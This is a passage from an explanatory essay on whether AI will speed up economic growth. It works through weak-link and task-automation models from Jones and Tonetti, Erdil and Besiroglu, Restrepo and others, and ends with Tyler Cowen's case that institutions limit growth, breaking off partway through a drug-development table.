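When s is small, the gain is roughly s × σ/(1−σ). Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2% if σ is 1/2, and by about 0.9% if σ is 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's baseline value. They also consider all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. Labour earns around two thirds of GDP, and they assume half of that pays for cognitive work, so s is one third. At σ = 0.3 the gain is 1.5 to the power 0.43, or about 19%, though their March draft gives 18%.

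The table gives the factor by which output rises for several cost shares.

| Cost share of the tasks AI takes over | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

For software, σ hardly matters, since even at 0.75 the gain is only 6%. For larger shares of the economy, it matters more than anything else in the calculation, and economists have only rough estimates of it. The published article seems to use a lower σ than the March draft. Conversable Economist, the blog of the journal's managing editor, reports a calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, taken as 50% of inputs, and GDP rises by 19%, which matches a σ of 0.2. The larger share of the economy and the lower σ almost exactly offset each other.

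The formula also holds the output of the other tasks fixed, so an accountant whose work AI takes over does nothing else afterwards. If all the workers and equipment that AI frees instead moved into the remaining tasks, and were as productive there as the people and equipment already doing them, output of those tasks would rise by a factor of 1/(1−s). The exponent in the formula would then change from σ/(1−σ) to 1/(1−σ), and automating cognitive work at σ = 0.3 would raise GDP by 78% instead of 19%. Both figures are finite, one-time gains, and the true figure probably lies between them, because accountants can't all become good electricians or nurses and retraining takes years.

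Jones argues that weak links may bring the risks of AI sooner even while they delay its benefits, because damage to a single link can do great harm. His example is someone using an AI with superhuman skill at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In the two-task example from the start, a tenfold improvement in one task raised output by 82%, but a tenfold deterioration would cut output to less than a fifth of what it was.

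### When a machine takes over a task

The infinite-productivity formula compares two states of the economy and does not describe how tasks pass to machines. In the 2019 model, people and machines each had a constant productivity at every task, and tasks passed to machines at an assumed rate. Jones and Tonetti let both productivities change over time, differently for each task, and let firms decide when to switch each task to machines.

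A firm assigns a task to a person or a machine, whichever does it at lower cost. A person's cost per unit of work is the wage divided by the amount of the task the person completes, and a machine's is the cost of renting it divided by the amount it completes. A task can therefore pass to machines because the machines get better at it or because wages rise.

Suppose a clerk processes a batch of invoices for $30 and a machine could do it for $50, so the clerk keeps the job. If the machine's cost falls by 5% a year, it reaches $30 after ten years, and the firm switches. The firm saves nothing on the day it switches, because the two methods then cost the same. This is why Jones and Tonetti find that the switch itself adds no productivity, and why one of their answers to how much growth comes from automation is zero.

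The gain comes later, as the machine improves. Ten years after the switch, it processes the batch for about $18, a saving of $12 that the firm would not have had if the clerk had kept the work. Automation moves a task from an input that improves slowly to one that improves fast, and the benefit grows for as long as that difference lasts.

Jones and Tonetti compare this with the entry of new firms. Apple and Google added very little to American output in their first year, so the entry of new firms can explain almost none of growth or almost all of it, depending on how many later years we count. Studies that compare automated factories with unautomated ones find that automation raises productivity because they include several years of the improvements that follow it.

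A firm saves nothing at the moment it automates a task only if costs change smoothly, so that it switches when the machine costs the same as a person. If a new machine can suddenly do for $1 what a person does for $30, the firm saves $29 on the day it switches. Jones and Tonetti allow for such a jump as an addition to the later gains, but they assume there were none when they measure the past. That simplification is reasonable for decades of tractors and machine tools. It is less safe for AI, because a single new model may do a task that earlier models failed at, for a tiny fraction of what a person costs.

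### What automation added from 1950 to 2023

Because of this model, Jones and Tonetti can split the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), which is output growth that more capital or labour doesn't explain, into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + (capital's cost share) × (machines' lead over people)

The baseline is how fast people improve at their tasks, plus gains from other sources such as better products. The lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. Because machines do only some of the tasks, the lead adds to growth only in proportion to capital's share of costs.

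Official statistics don't record how fast people improve at a given task, so Jones and Tonetti infer it. Between 1950 and 2023, effective labour per worker in American private business grew by 2.3% a year. They estimate that machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, which concentrated the same workforce on fewer tasks. When tasks are complements, this makes labour more effective, and at σ = 0.3 it adds 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4% a year. Subtracting that from 2.3% leaves a baseline improvement of −0.1% a year at a given task.

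People hardly improved in seven decades, which may seem odd, but the official figures already exclude the gains from longer schooling, and machines get the credit for whatever machines do. Jones and Tonetti say that, without a computer, a graduate today would probably not be much better than one from 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays.

TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital's share averaged 35%, so a baseline of about zero implies that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. This is a minimum because Jones and Tonetti assume that machines first take over the tasks on which labour costs are above average. They defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as complex mathematics, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa, as with walking.

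They then imagine that automation had stopped in 1950. Machines keep improving as fast as they did, but only on the roughly one-third of tasks they already performed. Their output becomes abundant and cheap while the human tasks stay scarce, so capital's share of costs falls to almost nothing by 2023, instead of reaching its actual 42%. Improvements in machines then affect a shrinking part of the economy, and at least 87% of TFP growth disappears. TFP actually multiplied by about 2.4 between 1950 and 2023, but with automation frozen it would have risen by about 12%.

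Jones and Tonetti made the same calculation for five industries.

| Sector | Years | Machines' lead, points a year (at least) | TFP growth, % a year | Share of TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in the first year (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950–2023 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 28% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 57% |
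| Retail trade | 1987–2017 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 50% |
| Software | 1987–2017 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 50% |
| Computers | 1987–2017 | 9.5 | 12.8 | 20% |

Private business loses most partly because the freeze lasts longest there, so the losses have more time to build up. In computers, the baseline was as much as 9% a year, so the industry would have grown fast even with a fixed set of automated tasks. Farming loses little because capital already earned a large share of its income and the machines' lead there was the smallest of the six.

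These figures come from Version 0.4 of the paper, dated 29 March 2026, which has a warning on its title page that the numbers may change. They had already changed since the January draft, in which Jones and Tonetti put the machines' lead at 5 points or more and found that freezing automation in 1950 would have wiped out essentially all TFP growth. By July, Bayesian Investor was using a σ of 0.2 to discuss the paper in a blog post, *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). In the March draft's checks, lowering σ from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the lead to 2.2 points and the lost growth to 57%, so a σ of 0.2 would probably put both between their values at 0.3 and 0.1. The estimated automation rate is a larger worry, because Jones and Tonetti obtained it by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines performed in each decade. If that rate is too high, so are the lead and the lost growth.

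One part of the accounting doesn't depend on ChatGPT. The same official data imply that the effective amount of capital per unit of capital fell by 1% a year, even though machines were plainly getting better. Young (2025) found this earlier with somewhat different data. The task model explains the fall as the result of firms spreading their capital over more and more tasks, so that each task got less of it. One would expect this if machines were steadily taking over new work, but it would be hard to explain if they had only been improving at their old work.

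The accounting implies that lasting growth from AI requires machines to keep taking over new tasks. Someone who expects AI to do that quickly can accept every number in the table and still forecast rapid growth. The historical record therefore supports a forecast of slow growth only if machines keep taking over tasks at roughly the past rate.

### Three ways the story can end

What happens in the very long run depends on the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities.

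In the first, people always do some of the work. Jones and Tonetti's candidates for tasks that people will perform for at least several decades include calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal. Suppose 5% of tasks are like this and machines become infinitely good at the other 95%. Output then depends entirely on the human tasks, and its growth falls to the rate at which people improve at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5% a year, a quarter of today's rate. Most of the growth since 1950 came from automating new tasks, and this economy has none left to automate. Labour's share of income rises towards 100%, as in Baumol's model, where the sector that can't improve ends up with nearly the whole workforce.

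Before that happens, output rises by a large one-time amount. With s at 95% and σ at 0.3, the formula gives an increase by a factor of 20 to the power 0.43, or about 3.6. At 2% growth, the American economy would take about 65 years to grow that much.

Like the formula's other results, the factor of 3.6 assumes that workers don't move between tasks. If everyone moved into the last 5% of tasks and did them equally well, each of those tasks would get twenty times as much labour, and output would rise by a factor of 72. Both figures start from an economy in which people do every task, but Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already did 81% of tasks in 2023, when labour earned 58% of income. From that starting point, and assuming labour is spread evenly over the human tasks, the remaining gain is a factor of about 2.2 if workers don't move and about 8.5 if they do.

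These gains are finite, but some are large. An 8.5-fold rise would add about 2 percentage points a year to growth if spread over a century, and about 7 if spread over 30 years. A permanent bottleneck limits how far output can rise, but we can infer little from that limit alone about how fast the economy will reach it.

The second possibility is that machines eventually take over every task, because wages have risen so far that a machine is cheaper for even the hardest one. Human tasks then no longer limit output. Machines produce more machines, which also keep improving, and growth becomes explosive. Capital's share of income goes to 100%.

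In the third, the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Each newly automated task raises capital's share of income, while better machines lower it by making what they produce cheaper. In Jones and Tonetti's version, these two effects balance, and capital's share stays at about 36% indefinitely, close to its level for most of the period since 1950.

Growth in this third case depends on how strongly new ideas pay for further ideas. In the model, people spend part of the economy's output on research, and research makes machines better. Suppose total output rises by 1%, so that research spending rises by 1% as well. Let Φ (phi) be the percentage by which the resulting ideas eventually raise output per person. If Φ is below one, each round of ideas is smaller than the one before, and output per person settles into steady growth at the rate

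Φ · n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. If Φ is above one, each round is larger than the last and growth explodes, even with a constant population.

Weak links affect growth through Φ, which falls when σ is lower and rises when automation is faster. Ideas also get harder to find. With the values Jones and Tonetti take from earlier research, sustaining 1% growth in the stock of ideas requires 3% growth in research spending. When they fit the model to private business since 1950, Φ is 0.95, and growth would eventually reach 19% a year with population growing by 1% a year. When they fit it to the computer industry, where machines improved much faster, Φ is about 2 and growth explodes.

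The 19% figure is sensitive to Φ. Long-run growth would be 9% a year if Φ were 0.9, and 4% if it were 0.8. Nobody can measure σ or the automation rate accurately enough to distinguish between these values. Growth also approaches its long-run rate slowly when Φ is just below one, which is why Jones and Tonetti's simulations can combine decades of modest growth with a very high final growth rate.

The model assumes that producing ideas takes the same mix of tasks as producing everything else, so any human task that holds back the economy also holds back research. This gives the slow-growth view an answer to the objection that AI could automate research first and produce enough new ideas to remove the other bottlenecks. The assumption is a simplification. Some kinds of research may consist mostly of tasks that machines can take over early, such as writing and testing code. It is closer to the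 truth for research that needs a technician to run an experiment or patients to enrol in a trial.

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) reach the third case by a different route. In *Data-Driven Automation*, they model an economy in which data both improves machines at the tasks they already do and lets them take on new ones. They derive the conditions that determine whether people permanently keep some tasks or machines take over all of them. Even when machines eventually take over every task, the last stretch is slow, because the share of tasks that people do declines as a power of time. If that power were −1, for example, the share would halve between year 10 and year 20, and halve again only by year 40. When capital can accumulate in the model, growth still becomes explosive, but wages stagnate in the long run.

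Jones and Tonetti don't claim to know which of the three cases applies. They chose the shape of their model to match the tasks that machines took over between 1950 and 2023, and that record contains no information about the tasks that will be hardest to automate. In their simulations, all three cases look almost the same for decades.

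## The case that the bottlenecks will be removed

Most people who expect AI to greatly speed up growth accept the arithmetic of weak links but doubt that human work will remain the weak link. They expect machines to take over every task, which is one of the three endings that Jones and Tonetti describe. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They also summarise a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, who gave explosive growth this century a 30% chance if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Jones and Tonetti list both works, along with a 2024 paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, among those that see explosive growth as possible.

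### Machines that make more machines

An economy can turn its own output into more machines, but not into more workers. Because machines need workers, extra machines add less and less. If capital earns about a third of income, 10% more machines raise output by only about 3%. If machines could do every task, 10% more machines would raise output by 10%, and the economy could repeat this every year. Its growth rate would be:

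growth = savings rate × (output ÷ capital) − depreciation

In the United States, the stock of capital is worth about three years of output, so output per unit of capital is about 1/3 a year. Suppose the economy saves 25% of its output and depreciation, the fraction of machines that wears out each year, is 5%. Growth is then 0.25/3 − 0.05, or 3.3% a year. If output per unit of capital were 1 a year instead, growth would be 0.25 − 0.05, or 20%.

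So removing people as a bottleneck makes growth explosive only if the machines that replace them are also cheap relative to what they produce. Assuming AI workers as productive as the average American worker and no other technical progress, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7) to build, where s is the savings rate. At a savings rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000.

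They then put the cost at almost exactly $15,000, using 2023 prices for AI chips and a best guess that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that cost, output per unit of capital would be 1.5 a year, since 0.2 × 1.5 is 30%.

This calculation ignores depreciation, although its price for computing assumes that a chip lasts three years, so about a third of the stock wears out each year. Erdil and Besiroglu note that with depreciation near 30%, the savings rate would have to double to 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached. The estimate of how much computing the brain does matters more. At 10¹⁶ operations a second, which is still plausible, an AI worker costs $150,000 and output per unit of capital falls to about 0.3, roughly today's level. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth then looks unlikely at 2023 prices. They expected hardware costs to halve every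 two and a half years, which would close the tenfold gap in a little over eight years. But they left out the cost of robot bodies and any rise in chip prices if everyone wanted AI workers at once.

They also raise the objection that AI workers would have to multiply what each existing person consumes, which may be harder without better products. When a population doubles, by contrast, output can double while each person consumes the same things as before. They reply that raising everyone to the living standard of the richest would multiply output many times over without any new technology.

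If machines also do research, growth can speed up instead of settling at a constant rate. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that doubling research effort in the United States eventually raises productivity by about 25%. If doubling the machines doubles output at a given level of productivity, then doubling both machines and research multiplies output by about 2.5. The larger output pays for more machines and research, so the next doubling comes sooner. Davidson similarly argues that growth accelerated for most of history because higher output increased the inputs that produced it. In his account, this stopped around 1900, when richer families began to have fewer children, and AI workers would restore the feedback.

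Some inputs, such as land, can't be produced. On the same estimate, growth still accelerates if doubling every input that can be produced raises output by at least 60%. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the solar energy reaching the Earth is about a thousand times the energy people use, and that people have built on only about 1.5% of the habitable land. They conclude that these limits leave room for output to grow at least a hundredfold. An economy growing 30% a year would grow a hundredfold in less than 18 years, so land and energy would eventually end explosive growth but might not prevent it from starting.

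The economy would also have to build power stations, factories and chip plants at unprecedented speed. China sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% at its fastest, and explosive growth needs twice that peak rate. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI would help with the building, which is plausible for design and planning but less clear for pouring concrete. The simulation model in *GATE* (2025) treats investment as a choice and includes the cost of expanding the capital stock quickly, so users can test how much the delays matter.

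### When computing can do any task

The weak-link formula also behaves differently when machines can do every task. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) analyzes an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of computing. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale and has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

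The two-task formula from the start, Y = 1/(0.5/a + 0.5/b), illustrates the result. Suppose that one unit of task a takes 1 unit of computing, one unit of task b takes 4, and the economy's one worker can produce 1 unit of b. With up to 2 units of computing, firms use all of it on a and leave b to the worker. Beyond that, they produce more by using some on b as well, and output becomes (computing + 4)/4.5. The worker counts as 4 units of computing because producing the same unit of b would take that much.

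| Units of computing | Output if machines can do only a | Output if machines can do both | Worker's share of output if machines can do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 67% |
| 20 | 1.90 | 5.33 | 17% |
| 200 | 1.99 | 45.3 | 2% |

If machines can do only task a, output never passes 2. If they can do both tasks, output grows almost in step with computing, even though the tasks are still just as hard to substitute for one another. A different σ would change the 4.5 but not the overall pattern. Bayesian Investor uses this reasoning to claim that the elasticity "ceases to matter" once the weak links are no longer human labour.

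The worker earns 0.89 in every row of the third column. If machines could never do b, the bottleneck would remain and the worker's pay would rise towards 2, even though total output would be far lower.

Restrepo proves that the result holds for any production function in which doubling every input doubles output. Output eventually grows as fast as computing does, and labour's share of income falls to zero. If computing also does the research, growth is faster by a fixed proportion. If 1% more ideas takes 3% more research, the figure used earlier, computing that grows by 20% a year would raise output by about 27% a year. Growth doesn't explode in his model because he takes the growth of computing as given. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, higher output pays for more AI workers, and that feedback can make growth explode.

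Restrepo argues that even if some work is never automated, it need not hold back growth. He calls work a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the work also does, or its marginal product rises without limit. He calls other work supplementary, and his tentative examples include the arts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges. Firms will automate all the bottlenecks, because otherwise some inputs would keep growing while the rest stayed fixed, but they may leave supplementary work to people permanently.

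This argument assumes that every kind of work can be done with a finite amount of computing and that computing grows without limit. Restrepo defends the first assumption even for therapy, asking whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly and was always available. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) respond with the example of sport in *Discussion*, their comment on his paper. They argue that people watch athletes to see human beings struggle and achieve something, which no amount of computing can supply.

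They have more serious doubts about the second premise. The annual improvement in microprocessors' performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. Graphics chips, which run most AI, kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can partly replace better hardware. According to Thompson and colleagues, algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was worth a 22,000-fold increase in the computing used to train language models, while more efficient hardware gave a 45-fold gain. But algorithms have theoretical limits too. Once both kinds of progress slow, more computing costs proportionally more money.

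The premise would also take a long time to come true. Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure for the brain, matching the brains of 8 billion people would take about 80,000 times as much computing as exists. If algorithms stayed the same, reaching that level would take about 16 years with capacity doubling every year, and more than 60 years with capacity growing 20% a year. Firms may also find that a task can be automated but isn't worth automating. Thompson and colleagues cite a study estimating that, for tasks computer vision can already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

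### If physical work resists

The short preprint *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) changes one premise of Restrepo's model by assuming that some essential physical tasks, such as skilled manual work, would take infinite computing power to automate, so machines never take them over. Bara presents the change as letting physical and cognitive tasks require different amounts of computing power, but Restrepo already allows the amount to differ from task to task, and only the infinite requirement changes the long-run outcome.

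With that change, labour keeps a permanent share of income, which Bara calls β. Growth is also slower than the growth of computing:

growth = (1 − β) × growth of computing + β × (growth of labour + growth of workers' productivity)

In Bara's numerical example, β is one half, the number of workers is fixed, and computing grows by about 22% a year. If workers' productivity is also fixed, output grows by about 10% a year, which is about five times the American average, despite a permanent physical bottleneck.

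It does so because Bara sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work, at exactly 1, where the slow input holds back output without capping it. With σ below 1, growth would fall towards the rate at which people improve at physical work, as in the first of the three endings Jones and Tonetti describe. The counter-model is a strong argument that workers will keep a share of income, but it is an argument against rapid growth only if σ is also low.

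The example also shows how much depends on whether the cost of physical work is infinite or just very high. Bara makes it finite, at ten million times the cost of cognitive work, and machines take over the cognitive task after 11.5 years and the physical one after about 92. Ten millionfold is the highest of the estimates Bara cites for the gap, which start at about a hundredfold. At a hundredfold, machines would take over the physical task after about 35 years.

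### The reward for fixing a bottleneck

Progress on one task raises the reward for progress on the others, so we would expect inventors and investors to turn to the bottlenecks. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti's model rules out this response. The model has a single stock of ideas that raises productivity on every task, so research can't concentrate on the tasks that hold output back.

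The objection is fair, but it doesn't by itself imply faster growth than in the past. Firms had the same incentive between 1950 and 2023, as wages rose and labour-saving inventions became more profitable. The estimate that machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year already includes the effect of any research this incentive prompted. For the future to be different, AI would have to make research respond more strongly to the incentive. Coey suggests AI could do this by helping scientists find and recombine earlier work and choose better hypotheses, but he cites only a growing number of anecdotes and no measurements.

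Coey also proposes adding digital workers to the model as a third input whose number grows with investment. But the existing model already lets machines completely replace people within any task they do well enough. Digital workers would be another kind of capital, and they would speed up growth only if they could do the bottleneck tasks at a reasonable cost. His point that AI can make people better at the bottleneck tasks they keep would change the model more, because the existing model assigns each task to either a person or a machine. He admits that suggesting such extensions is "vastly easier" than building them.

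Bayesian Investor's case depends on general-purpose robots, which the blog argues could do most of the remaining human tasks. It claims that the robots' software is no longer the main obstacle and that what remains is mostly ordinary hardware engineering. If so, the remaining weak links will be inputs like energy. Much of the evidence comes from AI's rapid progress on software and other cognitive benchmarks. The blog predicts that this progress will carry over to physical work, which Bara disputes.

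Farboodi and colleagues have the most complete model of how work on bottleneck tasks helps to automate them. In their model, every task produces data, whether people or machines do it, and machines learn from that data. Suppose that machines stopped taking over new tasks. As people kept doing the remaining tasks, data would accumulate and machines would get better at those tasks. Meanwhile, the Baumol effect would make machines ever cheaper relative to workers. Eventually it would cost less to have a machine do the next task than a person, so automation can't stop permanently, and it outpaces the Baumol effect.

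Machines eventually take over everything if σ ≤ 1/η, where η is between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly machines improve with more data. If η is 0.5, for example, four times as much data doubles a machine's productivity, and the condition is σ ≤ 2. Any economy whose tasks are complements meets the condition, because its σ is below 1 and 1/η is always more than 1.

This turns the usual role of complementarity around. When tasks are hard to substitute, the economy has to keep producing the ones with little data, so their data builds up. When tasks are easy to substitute, production can shift to the ones with plenty of data, and machines may never catch up on the others. (If data from one task helps with others, directly or through a chain of related tasks, full automation follows whatever σ is.)

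The model assumes that every task leaves a usable record, but a night with a confused patient leaves much less of one than a day of writing code. It also assumes that old data never loses its value and that machines improve without limit as data accumulates. Farboodi and colleagues derive the last assumption from the way language models' errors shrink with more training data, and they call the step from errors to economic productivity "substantial". Firms in the model don't take full account of what their data will be worth to the whole economy. When tasks are complements, a planner would initially put more capital than the market does into the tasks with little data. The reward for fixing a bottleneck is therefore smaller than the benefit to the economy, and a regulator who speeds up approvals collects none of it.

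### Doing without the scarce step

Producers can also change how they make things so as to need less of the scarce step, just as a ship can avoid a canal. Suppose that someone redesigns the two-task product so that it needs half as much of b, but ten times as much of a. Output becomes:

Y = 1 / (5/a + 0.25/b)

With a and b both at 1, this design yields 0.19 and the old design yields 1, so nobody would use the new one. With a at 100, it yields 3.33 and the old design yields 1.98. The new design becomes the better one once a passes 18. Past data will therefore tend to understate how far an economy can rearrange around a cheap input, because many useful designs were not worth trying while that input was expensive.

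Jones and Tonetti include a version of this in their model. The task of tilling the soil has always existed, but farmers have moved from hand tools to an ox and plough, and later to a satellite-guided tractor. Each new procedure acts like a rise in productivity on the old task. They also point out that σ is not the economy-wide elasticity between capital and labour once firms can move tasks from people to machines.

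But a redesign usually raises the limit on output without removing it. Even with unlimited a, the old design can produce at most 2 and the new one at most 4. Repeated redesigns could keep raising the limit, as long as engineers kept finding them and no law or custom required the scarce step.

Buyers can rearrange their spending too. Bayesian Investor thinks people may go on caring for dementia patients and playing professional sport, but that growth doesn't depend on those tasks. Thompson and colleagues similarly argue, more formally, that output could grow without limit even if machines could do only some tasks, provided that doing more of those tasks alone would keep raising output. They give an example of a production function in which growth in any single task would be enough, because the value of an extra unit of every other task stays bounded.

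Whether real spending works like this depends on what people want as they get richer. Buyers gave up Baumol's hand-made pottery, which supports the optimists, but parents kept buying schooling as it became more expensive, which supports the other side. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that people shift their spending towards healthcare, education and entertainment as incomes rise. All three still rely heavily on human work, and an economy that spends more and more on them will have slower measured growth, however many other goods it can produce.

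### Where the displaced workers go

Automating half of all work, at a σ of 0.2, raises output by 19% if the displaced workers stay idle. If they instead moved into the remaining tasks and doubled the output there, total output would rise to about 2.4 times its original level (2 × 1.19).

Erdil and Besiroglu use the same exponent as the earlier calculation for workers who move, 1/(1−σ). If machines can't do a fraction f of the tasks, and people and equipment start out spread evenly over all of them, output rises by a factor of

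(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

The table compares this with the factor when nobody moves. The last column gives the longest time the change could take and still produce average growth of 30% a year.

| Tasks left to people | σ | Output if workers stay put | Output if workers move | Longest transition for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 1.2 times | 2.4 times | 3 years |
| 25% | 1/3 | 2 times | 8 times | 8 years |
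| 10% | 0.2 | 1.8 times | 18 times | 11 years |
| 10% | 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times | 18 years |

Erdil and Besiroglu emphasise the example in the last row. They also consider the second row, where AI is too unreliable to do a quarter of all tasks without human supervision or decisions. They accept that this could well block explosive growth, but regard both numbers in that row as pessimistic.

If the displaced workers in the first row were only half as productive as the people already doing the remaining tasks, output would rise by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2.4. The table also assumes unlimited output on the automated tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI raised the input to every task only tenfold, output could not rise more than tenfold, even with full automation. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers.

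The same rule shows why fast growth could arrive late. Suppose machines take over one percentage point of all tasks each year and σ is 0.5. Output then grows by about 2% a year while the human share of tasks falls from 100% to 90%, and by about 15% a year while it falls from 20% to 10%. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that if full automation is possible, it is hard to construct a scenario without explosive growth at the end.

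Their conclusion depends on the last tasks being automated as quickly as the first. If automation continues at the past rate that Jones and Tonetti estimate, the human share shrinks by the same proportion every year, and the rule gives steady growth of about 3.4% a year at σ = 0.5.

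## The case that people and institutions are the main limit

The economist Tyler Cowen is optimistic about what machines will be able to do, but he expects AI to add only about half a percentage point to annual economic growth. He thinks that laws, organisations, politics and energy supply will hold back output long after intelligence has become cheap. He made this case in an interview with Patel published in January 2025 and in an essay a month later.

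### Cowen's exchange with Patel

Patel asked why AI would not push growth above 20% a year, and Cowen cited cost disease, also called the Baumol effect. He guessed that government consumption is about 18% of the American economy, healthcare almost 20% and education 6 or 7%, and that these sectors and non-profit organisations together make up half. The figures overlap, since a state school counts as both government and education. He expects these sectors to use AI badly and thinks replacing them would take about 30 years.

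Patel objected that cost disease depends on a limited supply of workers, whereas AI could give every barbershop a thousand times as many workers. Cowen replied that the problem is more general, because if production needs five factors and only intelligence becomes abundant, the other four become tighter constraints.

Patel then asked what Cowen would have told a farmer in 2000 BC who doubted that growth could ever speed up. Cowen said that he and the farmer would have agreed it would take a long time, and that he saw no sign of a coming boom in interest rates or share prices. When Patel brought up Jones's models, in which more people produce more ideas, Cowen said they relied too heavily on one factor and that the quality of the best people and institutions mattered more. Patel thought this contradicted the claim that restaurants would be the bottleneck. Cowen answered that all kinds of things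 frustrate even the best people. Most of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, he said, although the intelligence needed to supply it is not scarce.

Patel asked whether a company with a thousand times more of its best people would really grow no faster. Cowen said that wages rise surprisingly little with IQ, and that great success takes eight or nine strong traits together. He suggested sitting in on a university committee that is planning how to use AI in the curriculum. Patel said AI would be conscientious too, and would write the best reports the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had ever seen. Cowen agreed, and gave his estimate of half a point. He said a drug that used to take 20 years might take 10, which would transform the world over three or four decades but hardly be noticeable in any one year.

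Patel also saw a contradiction in expecting so little from billions of capable AI workers when Cowen's allies expect large gains from modest reforms to science funding and regulation. Cowen replied that diminishing returns, regulation and energy supply would limit the gains, and said new nuclear plants could take ten years or more. He also doubted that doubling the world's population would noticeably change the growth rate, though he accepted that a world with a tenth of today's people could not sustain today's economy.

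When asked to name the bottlenecks, Cowen pointed at the audience and said they were humans. He expects much more opposition to AI once it visibly changes the world, including from parents who raised their children for a different world. Patel's last example was China's long boom, and Cowen replied that it had started from an income of about $200 per person.

### Who has the better of it

Patel is right that if machines could cut hair, the price of a haircut would no longer follow wages. But people want only so many haircuts, so a thousandfold increase in barbers would mostly make haircuts cheap. Further growth would then depend on what buyers wanted next and how scarce it was.

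Cowen's reply is logically sound, but its strength depends on how many of the five factors stay scarce, which he didn't specify. Suppose the five factors have equal weight, σ is 1/2, and each factor starts at 1.

| Factors that AI makes a thousand times more plentiful | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One | 1.25 |
| Two | 1.67 |
| Three | 2.5 |
| Four | 5 |
| All five | 1,000 |

Cowen treats AI as an increase in one factor of production, while Patel treats it as an increase in the number of workers, who also bring diligence, time and, with robots, physical labour. The table supports Cowen's view as long as there is at least one factor that AI cannot increase, and Patel's if there is none.

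Patel's point about reform can be answered with the same numbers. Doubling one of the other four factors, such as the speed of institutions, adds 0.11 to output at the start and 0.18 once intelligence is abundant. Cowen can therefore believe without contradiction that AI alone does little and that reform does a lot.

His argument about population is weaker. If losing nine tenths of the world's people would be disastrous but doubling the population would do little for growth, the benefit of having more people must level off somewhere near today's population, and he gave no reason why it should. He cited Renaissance Florence, which produced extraordinary art with about 60,000 people. That shows a small city can achieve a lot, but not that a larger population would have added nothing.

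The half-point figure is also hard to derive from Cowen's premises. If the slow half of the economy keeps growing at 2% a year, the half that adopts AI quickly needs to grow at only 3% for total growth to reach 2.5%. If the fast half grew at 10%, total growth would start at nearly 6%. With σ at 1/2, total growth would then decline as the slow half took up a growing share of spending, but it would still average about 4% over the 30 years he allows for the slow sectors to change.

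Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who went through the interview point by point, also thought that Cowen's own expectations implied more than half a point of growth. He could make sense of the interview only by assuming that AI would not advance much beyond its current form. He accepted that energy could plausibly become a bottleneck, but only after an economy had grown a lot. That is a good objection to the half-point figure, though not to the idea of a limit. He is less fair when he says that Cowen treats the demand for intelligence as fixed, because diminishing returns require only that the other factors grow more slowly than intelligence.

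Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, repeated his half-point estimate and called it "very much a guess". Mowshowitz had guessed that the estimate had risen since the recording, which predated the announcement of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Cowen also added a version of Kremer's O-ring argument, in which people become the worst performers in the chain as machines improve, so most of the extra machine intelligence goes to waste. The argument applies only while a person remains in the chain, and Cowen exempts specialised calculations that machines do alone. He also cites the slow spread of earlier technologies such as electricity, which arguably took up to forty years, though he expects AI to spread faster.

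### A drug that takes twenty years

Suppose a drug needs ten years of discovery and laboratory work, eight years of trials in patients and two years for approval. These round numbers are chosen to add up to Cowen's 20 years.

| Change | Discovery | Trials | Approval | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 2 | 20 |
| Discovery takes half as long | 5 | 8 | 2 | 15 |
| Discovery is instant | 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
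| Every step takes half as long | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |

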